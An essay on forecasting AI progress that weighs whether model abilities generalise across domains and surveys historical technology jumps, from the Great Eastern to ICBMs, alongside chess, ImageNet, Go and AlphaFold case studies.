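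Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says gains already spread substantially from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, but he gives no figures, and his company sells the models. He puts a 90% chance on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His remaining technical doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

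Sutton himself is one of the sharpest critics of this stronger claim. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training, finds solutions to the problems the model is trained on. Sutton thinks that nothing in the procedure favours solutions that also work elsewhere, and that when a model does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he now regards language models as roughly a quarter of intelligence.

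In a related objection, Patel tells Amodei that a system that learned as people do shouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, computing power and custom practice tasks to learn how to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei replies that developers want enough variety in the training for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did, and aren't trying to teach every skill this way.

The spending on practice tasks fits both views. A better test would be whether each new domain needs less special training than the last, as the general view implies. SemiAnalysis gives one example in favour of the general view, saying that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 could work out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to do so. Outsiders can't easily confirm such cases because they don't know everything a model was trained on.

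High general scores don't guarantee competence at a particular job, either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index. A shared ability could be rising quickly and still fall short of that standard, so the result is stronger evidence against using the index to predict performance on real work than against the general view.

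### A shared base with additions

A simple equation can express the mixed view:

ability in a domain = w × G + S

G is the shared base, w is how much the domain benefits from it, and S is the gain from work aimed at that domain. The local view is that w is close to zero, and the general view is that S is small.

Suppose the base adds 10 units a year to both mathematics and nursing, and targeted training adds another 10 to mathematics. Mathematics then improves by 20 units a year and nursing by 10. If a new method doubles the targeted gain, mathematics speeds up to 30 and nursing stays at 10. If it doubles the growth of the base instead, mathematics also speeds up to 30, but nursing speeds up to 20. The mathematics scores are identical in both cases, so a forecaster has to look at a domain nobody targeted to tell whether the breakthrough was general.

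Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* fits this picture, since it describes abilities that "spike" near checkable domains. Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores also offers some support. Apart from general capability, the clearest pattern in the scores distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's focus on coding, but the pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence that abilities are separate.

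The mixed view can fit almost any result if its supporters decide afterwards how much of a gain came from the base. They can avoid this by naming the targeted domains in advance and predicting that the others will also improve, but more slowly. Epoch suggests a similar test, checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data follow general capability. However, it is hard to know what counts as unusual for a model whose training data is secret.

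### What each view predicts

| Observation | Local view | General view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between benchmark scores | Weak among models released at about the same time | Strong even among those models, and on unusual tasks | Strong, with exceptions that match developers' priorities |
| Growth rates by domain | Very different, and highest where checking is cheap and spending is high | Similar, even if some domains start far behind | Positive everywhere, and higher in targeted domains |
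| Timing of accelerations | Separate, following new data, checkers or spending in each domain | Close together across domains | Some shared, others limited to one domain |
| Training on one domain alone | Little or no gain elsewhere | Gains in most other domains | Smaller gains elsewhere, largest in related domains |

Correlations are the weakest of these tests. Suppose two teams work independently on a company's models, and each year one adds 10 points to the mathematics score while the other adds 10 points to the nursing score. The two scores would correlate perfectly across five yearly models. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations in this way. *ADELE technical blog* also notes that one study of language models found a single general factor while another found three.

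Differences in growth rates are more informative than differences in level. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, but if both doubled every six months, visual computer use would stay about three years behind. In comments on Ho's article, one reader expected benchmarks that closely track economic output to improve more slowly than others. Thomas Kwa, who studies time horizons at METR, predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but improve at similar rates.

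Simultaneous accelerations in several domains are ambiguous evidence, because developers may have applied one new method to all of them in the same year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three measures that lean towards mathematics and programming, but not on a fourth built from unusual coding problems.

Training on one domain alone is the most direct test, since the experimenter controls what the model is trained on. But the result can depend on which domain is chosen. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* found that training on mathematics helped with code more than training on code helped with mathematics. Sutton adds that new training can damage old abilities, which none of the three views predicts. The starting model has also usually been trained on text about both domains, so further training in one may bring out a skill it already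 had in the other. To rule that out, someone would have to train a model from scratch with the second domain left out.

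## How often technologies have jumped

Whether one insight can transform a field depends partly on how common jumps are. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts counted jumps in 38 trends from 21 areas, ranging from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis. Ten events clearly brought more progress at once than the earlier rate would have brought in a century.

### How AI Impacts chose its cases

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They dropped many suggestions because they couldn't find a measure with usable data. They also skipped measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. At the end of 2019, they had yet to start or finish investigating around fifty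 suggestions.

The 38 trends included 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them at least a hundred years. Only 14 were both large and robust, meaning a clear break from the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* shows why robustness matters. Columbus's second voyage was so much faster than his first that it counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But his crew had learned from the first trip and knew where they were going. With so few earlier crossings on record, ordinary variation in sailing times could also look like a jump.

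The 14 large, robust jumps came from ten events, because one event can raise several related measures. The table gives the sizes that AI Impacts calculated. The causes are mostly Grace's suggestions, and some are guesses.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a run of five record pyramids |
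| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Iron construction and an ambitious engineer |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A lasting cable, after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a gun that could frighten a distant city |
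| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft could at last fly far enough |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design and a very busy crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | Nuclear fission |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets could at last fly far enough |
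| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 | A new class of materials |

Only two of the ten, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed closely from a discovery in basic science. From a quick look, Grace estimates that there were about 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century. So most of these advances produced no jump of this size in any trend AI Impacts examined, although it examined only a few of the trends they could have affected.

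As far as anyone knows, the Paris Gun needed no new science. It fired shells about 25 miles up, but it was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels. Perhaps armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

Famous inventions often turned out not to have caused jumps. Penicillin produced none in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective drug, though a much more unpleasant one. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of a very uncertain trend, and American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it. The printing press changed the rate of progress: the number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43. Telecommunications capacity rose smoothly from 1840 to 2015, right through the change from copper wires to optical fibre. (Neither of the two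 AI trends in the set, for chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years.)

### Four rates from the same data

AI Impacts reports that 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, or one every thousand years. These jumps made up 1.4% of new data points and accounted for 14% of all progress.

Those figures are compatible because they measure jumps against different totals. For example, if three of ten trends have one large jump each, 30% of trends have a jump. If each of the ten trends covers 300 years and contains 21 new records, there are three jumps in 3,000 years, or 0.001 a year, and three in 210 records, or 1.4%. In the real data, jumps supplied 38% of progress in the trends that had any. If that share also holds for the three trends in the example, jumps supply about 11% of progress averaged over all ten, which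 is not far from 14%.

Large jumps made up 1.4% of the records but 14% of the gain, so on average each was about ten times the size of an average step. The other 86% of the gain came from smaller steps or from jumps too doubtful to count as robust.

The yearly rate is the least reliable of the four. When AI Impacts pools the years of all its trends, it gets about 0.02% a year instead of 0.1%. A few trends that reach back thousands of years, with hardly any early data, can lower the pooled rate this much. For example, if one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has a single jump in 9,900, the average of their yearly rates is about 0.5%, but the pooled rate is two jumps in 10,000 years, or 0.02% a year.

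Neither rate describes the modern period well, because most of the jumps happened after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better. Jumps don't seem to have become more common over that period, and Grace notes that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 happened by 1960.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow fields. Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the height of the tallest structures had grown from 5 metres to 13 over 7,000 years, so a century of progress was about 11 centimetres. A technology that doubles in performance every two years would have to improve about a quadrillionfold at once to get a century ahead. No plausible insight could do that, so the absence of century-long jumps in a fast-moving field is only weak evidence against sudden advances there.

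### Why 32% is at best an upper bound

The researchers were looking for jumps, so their sample overrepresents them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 technological trends, or 5%, contain a large jump. People asked for examples name 25 of those 50, along with 50 other trends that merely sound dramatic. A careful count would find a large jump in 25 of the 75 trends named, or 33%, which is more than six times the true rate. AI Impacts calls its figure a loose upper bound for similar trends.

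There are reasons to think the true rate isn't tiny, though. The group studied some trends only for short periods, so it may have missed jumps outside them. Grace also says the researchers found many jumps where they weren't especially looking, and that she ended the project thinking jumps were more common than she had at the start. She expects some errors in the list of ten events, but would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three.

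The rate also depends on what counts as one case. AI Impacts followed several measures of the same thing, such as four for the height of buildings and other structures. If each area counts as one case, the ten events fall in nine of 21 areas, or 43%. A whole area, such as "shipping" or "biology", has many chances to have a jump, so its rate should be higher than that of a single measure.

For a claim that AI will transform a field, the most relevant trends are those that track how well a product does its main job, such as cotton ginned per person per day. AI Impacts had only six such trends. They contained two jumps of more than ten years' progress and none of more than a hundred, a much lower rate than for single product features. But with only six trends, even if each had a 32% chance of containing a large, robust jump, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of them did.

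### Two thresholds over the Atlantic

Aircraft and rockets improved steadily, but neither could affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until it could travel the whole way. The record therefore jumped when each first made the crossing.

The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour. The fastest liners did not average that speed until 1909, so Grace calculates that a Flyer with enough range to cross the Atlantic would have been about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a jump. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged 106 knots, which was 351 years ahead of the trend. The jump was this large because aircraft had become much faster by the time they could make the crossing. Liners had gained speed only gradually over eighty years of competing for a speed title.

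The date depended partly on money and politics. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the first flight but suspended it during the First World War, and several teams prepared to fly once the war was over.

With missiles, physics required a large jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so how far it gets depends on how fast it is going when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, its greatest range is:

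range = v² / g

Here v is the missile's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. The missile needs a speed of around 5,000 metres per second to cover the shortest crossing, which is 1,600 miles, or about 2,600 kilometres. At the best launch angle, 45 degrees, its horizontal speed is about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' record for 1945 crossed at 288 knots.

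The Soviet R-7 missile, tested in August 1957, probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts it about 500 years ahead of the trend in speed, and at least 100 years ahead given the uncertainty about its exact speed. If it had been less than a century ahead, it would have flown at under 2,314 knots and come down within 300 kilometres.

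A plot of only the fastest Atlantic crossings would have given no warning of either event. Someone who also plotted the range of aircraft, or the speed of rockets, could have seen that a new technology was improving faster than the record holder and estimated when it would be able to compete. There would have been no jump in missile speed if aircraft had been improving as quickly as rockets.

### A discovery that opened a faster rate

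Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, identified in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record had risen slowly but was still below 30 kelvin, which physicists took to be roughly the limit under the accepted theory. Then researchers found a ceramic, one of a class of materials called cuprates, that worked at 35 kelvin. Within a year, researchers had found another cuprate that worked at 93 kelvin.

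AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) counts the first cuprate superconductor as a jump of 26 years of progress at the previous rate. The second raised the record by 58 degrees, a jump of 140 years. The insight that such a ceramic could superconduct at all came with the first, smaller jump. The first temperature understated the importance of the discovery, and its conflict with existing theory was a better sign.

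The faster rate that followed, 5.7 degrees a year, is an average of a short burst and a much slower period after it. The record reached about 125 kelvin by 1988 but was only a little above 130 in 1993. If a forecaster in 1988 had assumed that the pace of the previous two years would continue, they would have predicted about 350 kelvin for 1993, well above room temperature.

Jumps often come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace found a fairly sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump. In flight speed records, for example, the British Fairey Delta 2 jet was 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956, and the average gain rose from 16 miles per hour a year to 129. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that someone should check, but if it is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress.

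Part of the link probably comes from how jumps are measured. If a record has been rising by 1 unit a year and starts rising by 10, a measurement two years later will be 20 units higher. That is 20 years of progress at the old rate in two years, so it counts as a jump of 18 years even though only the rate changed. AI Impacts usually starts a new trend only after two fast steps in a row, so it will first record a sharp enough change of rate as a jump.

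The link is also weaker for predicting what follows a jump. The twenty trends with at least one jump had 88 in total, many without any lasting change of pace. After the series of Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) used the Royal Navy's biggest warships instead. This is reasonable because the liner *Persia*, the largest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern*, was only slightly bigger than those warships. The navy's *Duke of Wellington* of 1852 measured 3,759 tons on an old scale of cargo capacity,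 and the *Great Eastern* measured 22,990. On an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by capacity and 407 by weight.

The hyperbola fits the earlier warships better than the usual linear and exponential trends do. One divided by the cube of each record ship's capacity falls in a nearly straight line that reaches zero, meaning an infinitely large ship, in about 1869. The navy's ships made eleven jumps by capacity and six by weight on the usual trends, but none on the hyperbola. At least three of the ships that count as jumps used no strikingly new technology, so a badly fitting curve seems a more likely explanation than a series of breakthroughs. These 17 jumps are nearly a fifth of the 88 in the whole investigation, but each represents less than a century of progress, so none affects the count of ten large events.

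The hyperbola fit past ship sizes well, but it implied an infinitely large ship in 1869. A good fit to old records therefore doesn't make a curve safe to extrapolate.

Another way to measure a lead is by how long others took to catch up. The forecaster Nuño Sempere did this for ship length in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate check on some of the same questions. The *Great Eastern* was 211 metres long, almost twice the length of earlier ships, and a longer ship did not appear until 1899, 41 years later. By tonnage, the wait was 43 years. The jump equalled 400 years of progress at the earlier rate, but other builders closed the gap in about four decades because shipbuilding sped up. A jump's size in years therefore measures how far ahead of the old trend it was, which can be very different from how long its lead lasts.

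Sempere found the same sensitivity in the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if every hour saved counts equally, and 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally. Measured the same two ways, the move from sailing expeditions to liners and trains around 1870 was 740 and 1,986 years ahead. Sempere prefers something like the second measure, because the first would eventually predict negative travel times.

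However large the *Great Eastern*'s lead was, much of it came from poor business judgment. The ship's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, used several new methods, including a double iron hull. But the owners expected to take $700,000 from its first voyage to America and got $120,000. A determined person with enough money can push one feature of a product far ahead of its trend, and others may not follow because the feature isn't worth the price.

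### A count of fifty technologies

Sempere estimated how often technologies jump by taking 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not chosen them for their jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. These include aviation, printing, aluminium, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA.

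He then assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. To estimate the yearly rate, he measured how long each technology had existed before its first big jump, counting from 1750 at the earliest and leaving out printing. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of roughly 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Multiplying this by the 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

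That is the same yearly rate as AI Impacts', but the agreement isn't strong confirmation. Sempere's one-third discount is close to the 32% of trends that passed the test in the earlier investigation, so his result partly depends on that investigation. The two yearly rates also cover different periods, one starting in 1750 and the other, in some cases, thousands of years earlier.

One of the researchers behind the earlier count questioned the discount. Eight of Sempere's 50 technologies were also in that count. He had listed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and the detailed investigation confirmed three of those seven, a little over 40%. But some of his categories, such as robotics, were very broad, and a broad category may contain a jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to choose between 32% and 40%, which seems right. When he split his list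 into broad and narrow technologies, 24% of each group had big jumps.

Another critic went through the 12 big jumps and disputed several of them:

- The Wright brothers' first flights went from nothing to something, but few people had been working on the problem and the Flyer had little practical effect.
- The rise of petroleum after 1850 was a jump in how much people used, and may not have been one in how cheaply they could heat their homes or travel.
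- Ford sped up car production at a time when hardly anyone had tried to make it fast.
- The MOSFET, the transistor that made integrated circuits possible, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. The number of calculations a dollar could buy kept growing at nearly the same rate when it appeared. (Sempere had marked this one only as a "maybe".)

The critic nevertheless accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. He and Sempere disagreed more about what this implies for AI. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to 30%, with a 2% chance a year if it happens at all, and admitted he had no principled way to choose those numbers. The critic was considering a jump at the moment when machines reach roughly human ability, and argued that this should be much less likely than a jump at some point. Both can be right, because a field with a long history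 has many moments when a jump could occur.

Some readers rejected the exercise. One argued that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables can make a development look continuous, and that it is better to ask whether it was sudden for the people who had to respond. Large steamships had developed over decades, but their arrival was still sudden for Japan under the shoguns. This is a fair objection to using the counts to measure how much warning the public will get, but they can still be used as evidence about whether researchers can suddenly get far ahead of a trend.

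### Steps and waits

Most progress comes in steps far too small for either count to include. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) studied these small steps for 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 years of data, or about 32 years for each technology. Its purpose was to help managers choose between rival technologies such as liquid-crystal and plasma screens.

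The Step And Wait model treats a technology's performance as flat until an improvement arrives, then flat again at the new level. It predicts how long each wait will last and how large the next step will be, using facts such as the technology's age, its past steps and the number of competing technologies. It predicted performance better than traditional smooth curves. Moore's law, the rule that performance doubles at regular intervals, did not hold for every technology, even within one market.

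Small errors in an assumed rate of progress compound quickly. People quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months or every 12. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives an improvement of about 100 times, while doubling every 12 months gives about 1,000 times. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate would mistake ordinary progress at the faster rate for a breakthrough.

Sood and colleagues also found that a technology's past steps helped predict its later ones. Technologies that had already had many steps tended to have smaller ones with shorter waits, while those with long average waits continued to have large steps. The researchers suggest that the pattern depends on whether an industry shares a goal. Makers of magnetic disks spent thirty years trying to store more data in the same area, so their disks improved often, by small amounts. Without a common goal, firms work on different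 things and wait longer to release something better.

Where more technologies competed, steps were smaller, as Christiano would expect of a crowded field, but they also came less often. The researchers think this is because money and people are spread more thinly. So competition between technologies may make jumps smaller without making progress faster or steadier. This may not apply when many companies work on the same technology, as most leading AI developers now do.

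Technologies in the same market also tended to improve in similar ways. This is a reason to use separate base rates for robotics, mathematics and biology, based where possible on each field's own record, rather than one rate for all technology. It doesn't show whether a large step in one market causes steps in others, because similar technologies could share a pattern of progress without their gains spreading to the rest.

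## Whether earlier AI fields jumped one at a time

Chess, image recognition, Go and protein structure prediction each had a result widely called a breakthrough. People expected one in self-driving cars for years before driverless taxis arrived. These cases are more comparable to a new AI claim than steamships or superconductors are, and they also show what happened in other AI fields after a success in one.

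### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best position it can force. Since a typical position has about 35 legal moves, the number of possible lines grows very quickly with depth. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, drops a line once it proves worse than one the program has already found. If the program searches moves in the best order, this cuts the effective number of choices per move to about the square root of 35, or six. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites a consistent estimate that a program must run six times faster to search one level deeper.

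Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 50 points higher should score about 57%, and one rated 230 points higher about 79%. Between 1985 and 2007, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list gained around 50 points a year. Faster computers probably account for much of this. According to programmers' folklore, doubling processor speed adds 60 points, so a doubling every two years would add about 30 points a year, leaving 20 for better software.

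AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump on the Swedish rating list between 1984 and 2018. In 2008 the best rating was four years ahead of the trend, which stood out only because the rest of the record was so regular. The Swedish testers had moved some programs to a faster computer with four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other lists that hadn't changed their hardware also jumped when it appeared, so part of the advance came from the program itself. Someone who saw only the Swedish list could have mistaken the effect of the faster computer for better programming.

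The Swedish list doesn't include the most famous event in computer chess, the defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue. The list compares programs on standard hardware, so it can't show how far ahead a purpose-built machine was. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match 4–2 (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then upgraded the machine heavily and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½.

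Deep Blue searched 200 million chess positions a second. Twelve years later, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, Pocket Fritz 4 played at grandmaster level on a mobile phone while searching fewer than 20,000 a second. Better software had made up for the ten-thousandfold difference in search speed, and there was no single year in which ordinary programs improved suddenly.

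### Image recognition

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program got a photograph right if the correct category was among its five best guesses. The winner had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010, as AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports, and lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) put the 2011 winner at about 26%. In 2012 AlexNet, from a team at the University of Toronto, got 16.4% wrong. Every other entrant still missed at least 25%. (Some accounts give 15.3%, the score of a version that learned from extra images.)

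AlexNet was a convolutional neural network. Such a network learns small filters and slides each one over the whole image, so the same filter can detect an edge anywhere. A filter in AlexNet's first layer is 11 pixels square and needs only 363 weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A unit connected to every point of a colour image 224 pixels wide and high would need about 150,000 weights, and it would have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. AlexNet's later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects.

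Researchers had used convolutional networks to read handwritten digits since the late 1980s. By 2012 they also had 1.2 million labelled photographs to train on and graphics cards fast enough to do the training. The Toronto team needed only two gaming cards and about a week, so other laboratories could copy the method cheaply. Paying people to label the photographs had cost more than the training.

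AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet's result three years ahead of trend if the error rate falls by equal amounts each year, four if it falls by equal percentages, and six if its reciprocal rises steadily. All three figures depend on only two earlier contests. The error rate fell by a little over two points between those contests, which were a year apart. At that rate, AlexNet's improvement of nearly ten points would have taken about four years, and it took one, which gives the three-year figure. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been 27% instead of 26%, the same calculation would put AlexNet almost eight years ahead.

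The faster progress after AlexNet is better evidence that something changed than AlexNet's own modest jump. After AlexNet, the winning error rate fell by about 40% a year, compared with 8% between the first two contests. By 2015 it was 3.6%, below the 5.1% of the more accurate of two people who had tried the task.

Someone who relied on the field's experience would probably have missed it. In 2012 the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that vision and language software tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. Grace's 2013 report quotes both this and his later remark that startling improvements do sometimes occur. His example was a contest win by Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers.

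### Go

The search method that worked in chess failed in Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts around 150 moves, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Even ideal pruning would leave about 16 choices per move, and nobody could write a reliable rule for scoring a half-finished game. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors did little to improve Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

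In 2006, Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which removed the need for a scoring rule. The program plays many quick, partly random games from the current position to the end and counts the wins. It then spends more time on moves that have done well, but still tries neglected ones in case their early results were misleading. Many processors can share this work, so extra computing power became useful again.

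Go players measure strength partly by handicap stones, which are free moves for the weaker side. One amateur rank is worth about one stone. In prize matches before 2000, the best programs gained a little under a stone a year on average, with four stones in one year and none over another three years. From 2009 to 2013 a leading program, Zen, gained close to one rank a year. So tree search seems to have kept Go programs improving at about their old pace rather than speeding them up, and a field may need a new idea now and then just to stay on its trend.

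DeepMind's AlphaGo added convolutional networks, which treated the 19-by-19 board as an image. A "policy network" estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and a "value network" estimated who would win from a given position. During its search, AlphaGo repeatedly picked the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term, the bonus. Suppose two moves have equal results, but the network gives one a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.05. AlphaGo tries the first move first. After eight tries, its bonus has shrunk to about 0.044c, below the second move's 0.05c, so the search turns to the second. AlphaGo thus ignored most of the 250 moves without permanently ruling any out.

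AlphaGo scored the positions it reached by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. This worked better than either method alone, and the version that used the average won at least 95% of its games against other versions.

DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A second copy then improved by playing older versions of itself. The value network at first memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions, because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result. DeepMind fixed this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

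In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It also won 494 of 495 games against other programs. The size of the jump is easier to judge from its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest of those programs. AlphaGo won 77% of them despite giving Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. If that handicap is worth about 3.5 ranks, the assumption used on computer-go.info, and a 77% win rate is worth another 0.9, AlphaGo was about 4.4 ranks stronger. At one rank a year, that is a little over four years of progress. A version running on many machines beat the single-machine version 77% of the time, which adds nearly another year.

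Four or five years is close to Christiano's estimate of "a few". Some of the gain came from money. AlphaGo's larger version ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, from the day before AlphaGo's match with the champion Lee Sedol, that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from a rating of about 2,200 to over 3,000, a gain of more than three amateur ranks. With a single graphics chip, it would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas individuals or pairs wrote many of AlphaGo's rivals. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more, according to a course timeline from the University of Alberta.

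Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. Without any search, the improved policy network won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games per move. The best earlier network of this kind, trained only on human moves, had won 11%.

Rival programs were also improving before AlphaGo's victory became public. Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks within months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached a high amateur rank in January 2016. Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was one year off. But the designer of Crazy Stone had expected it to take another decade.

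AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. That October DeepMind announced a version that had learned entirely by playing itself and beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. On the Elo scale, that margin corresponds to a gain of about one and a half amateur ranks in five months, although games between related programs can exaggerate such differences. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner to superhuman. The last part, from beating the European champion to beating the world's best player, took 19 months.

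### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can fit a method to the answers.

The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of the chain that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions after the judges line up the predicted and true structures. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the chain within those distances would score about 84.

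In the hardest category, where no similar structure is available to guide the prediction, the best team's median score was around 40 in 2016, after a decade with little improvement. DeepMind's first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all categories, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

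Both systems relied on evolutionary evidence about which amino acids are close together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit. By comparing related proteins from many species, a program can find positions that change together and infer that they are close. The 2018 system used a convolutional network to turn these patterns into a map of distances between all pairs of amino acids, much as AlexNet turned pixels into object labels. A second step then folded the chain to match the map.

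AlphaFold 2 replaced most of this with attention, a method from machine translation in which each part of the input draws on the other parts most relevant to it. Amino acids far apart along the chain can end up side by side when the protein folds. Attention connects them directly, while a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. DeepMind also built some geometry into the network. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart, so the network repeatedly revised its representation of each pair using the other pairs.

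The size of this jump depends heavily on which earlier trend it is measured against. If the best score had been rising by one point a year, which is a generous estimate, the 19-point gain of 2018 was 17 years ahead of trend, and the further 28-point gain of 2020 was 26 years ahead. But if the two years to 2018 set a new trend of 9.5 points a year, AlphaFold 2 was only about one year ahead of it. The proteins also changed from contest to contest, and the score's maximum of 100 distorts the size of gains. Protein structure is still the best candidate for a ten-year jump among these cases, because scores barely rose for a decade and then doubled in four years.

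Computing power explains less of the advance in protein structure prediction than of the advance in Go. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to perhaps 100 to 200 graphics chips, a modest amount for a large laboratory in 2020. The data had cost far more to produce, since it included about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over half a century and made public. DeepMind supplied the network design and a full-time team of engineers that few university groups could afford.

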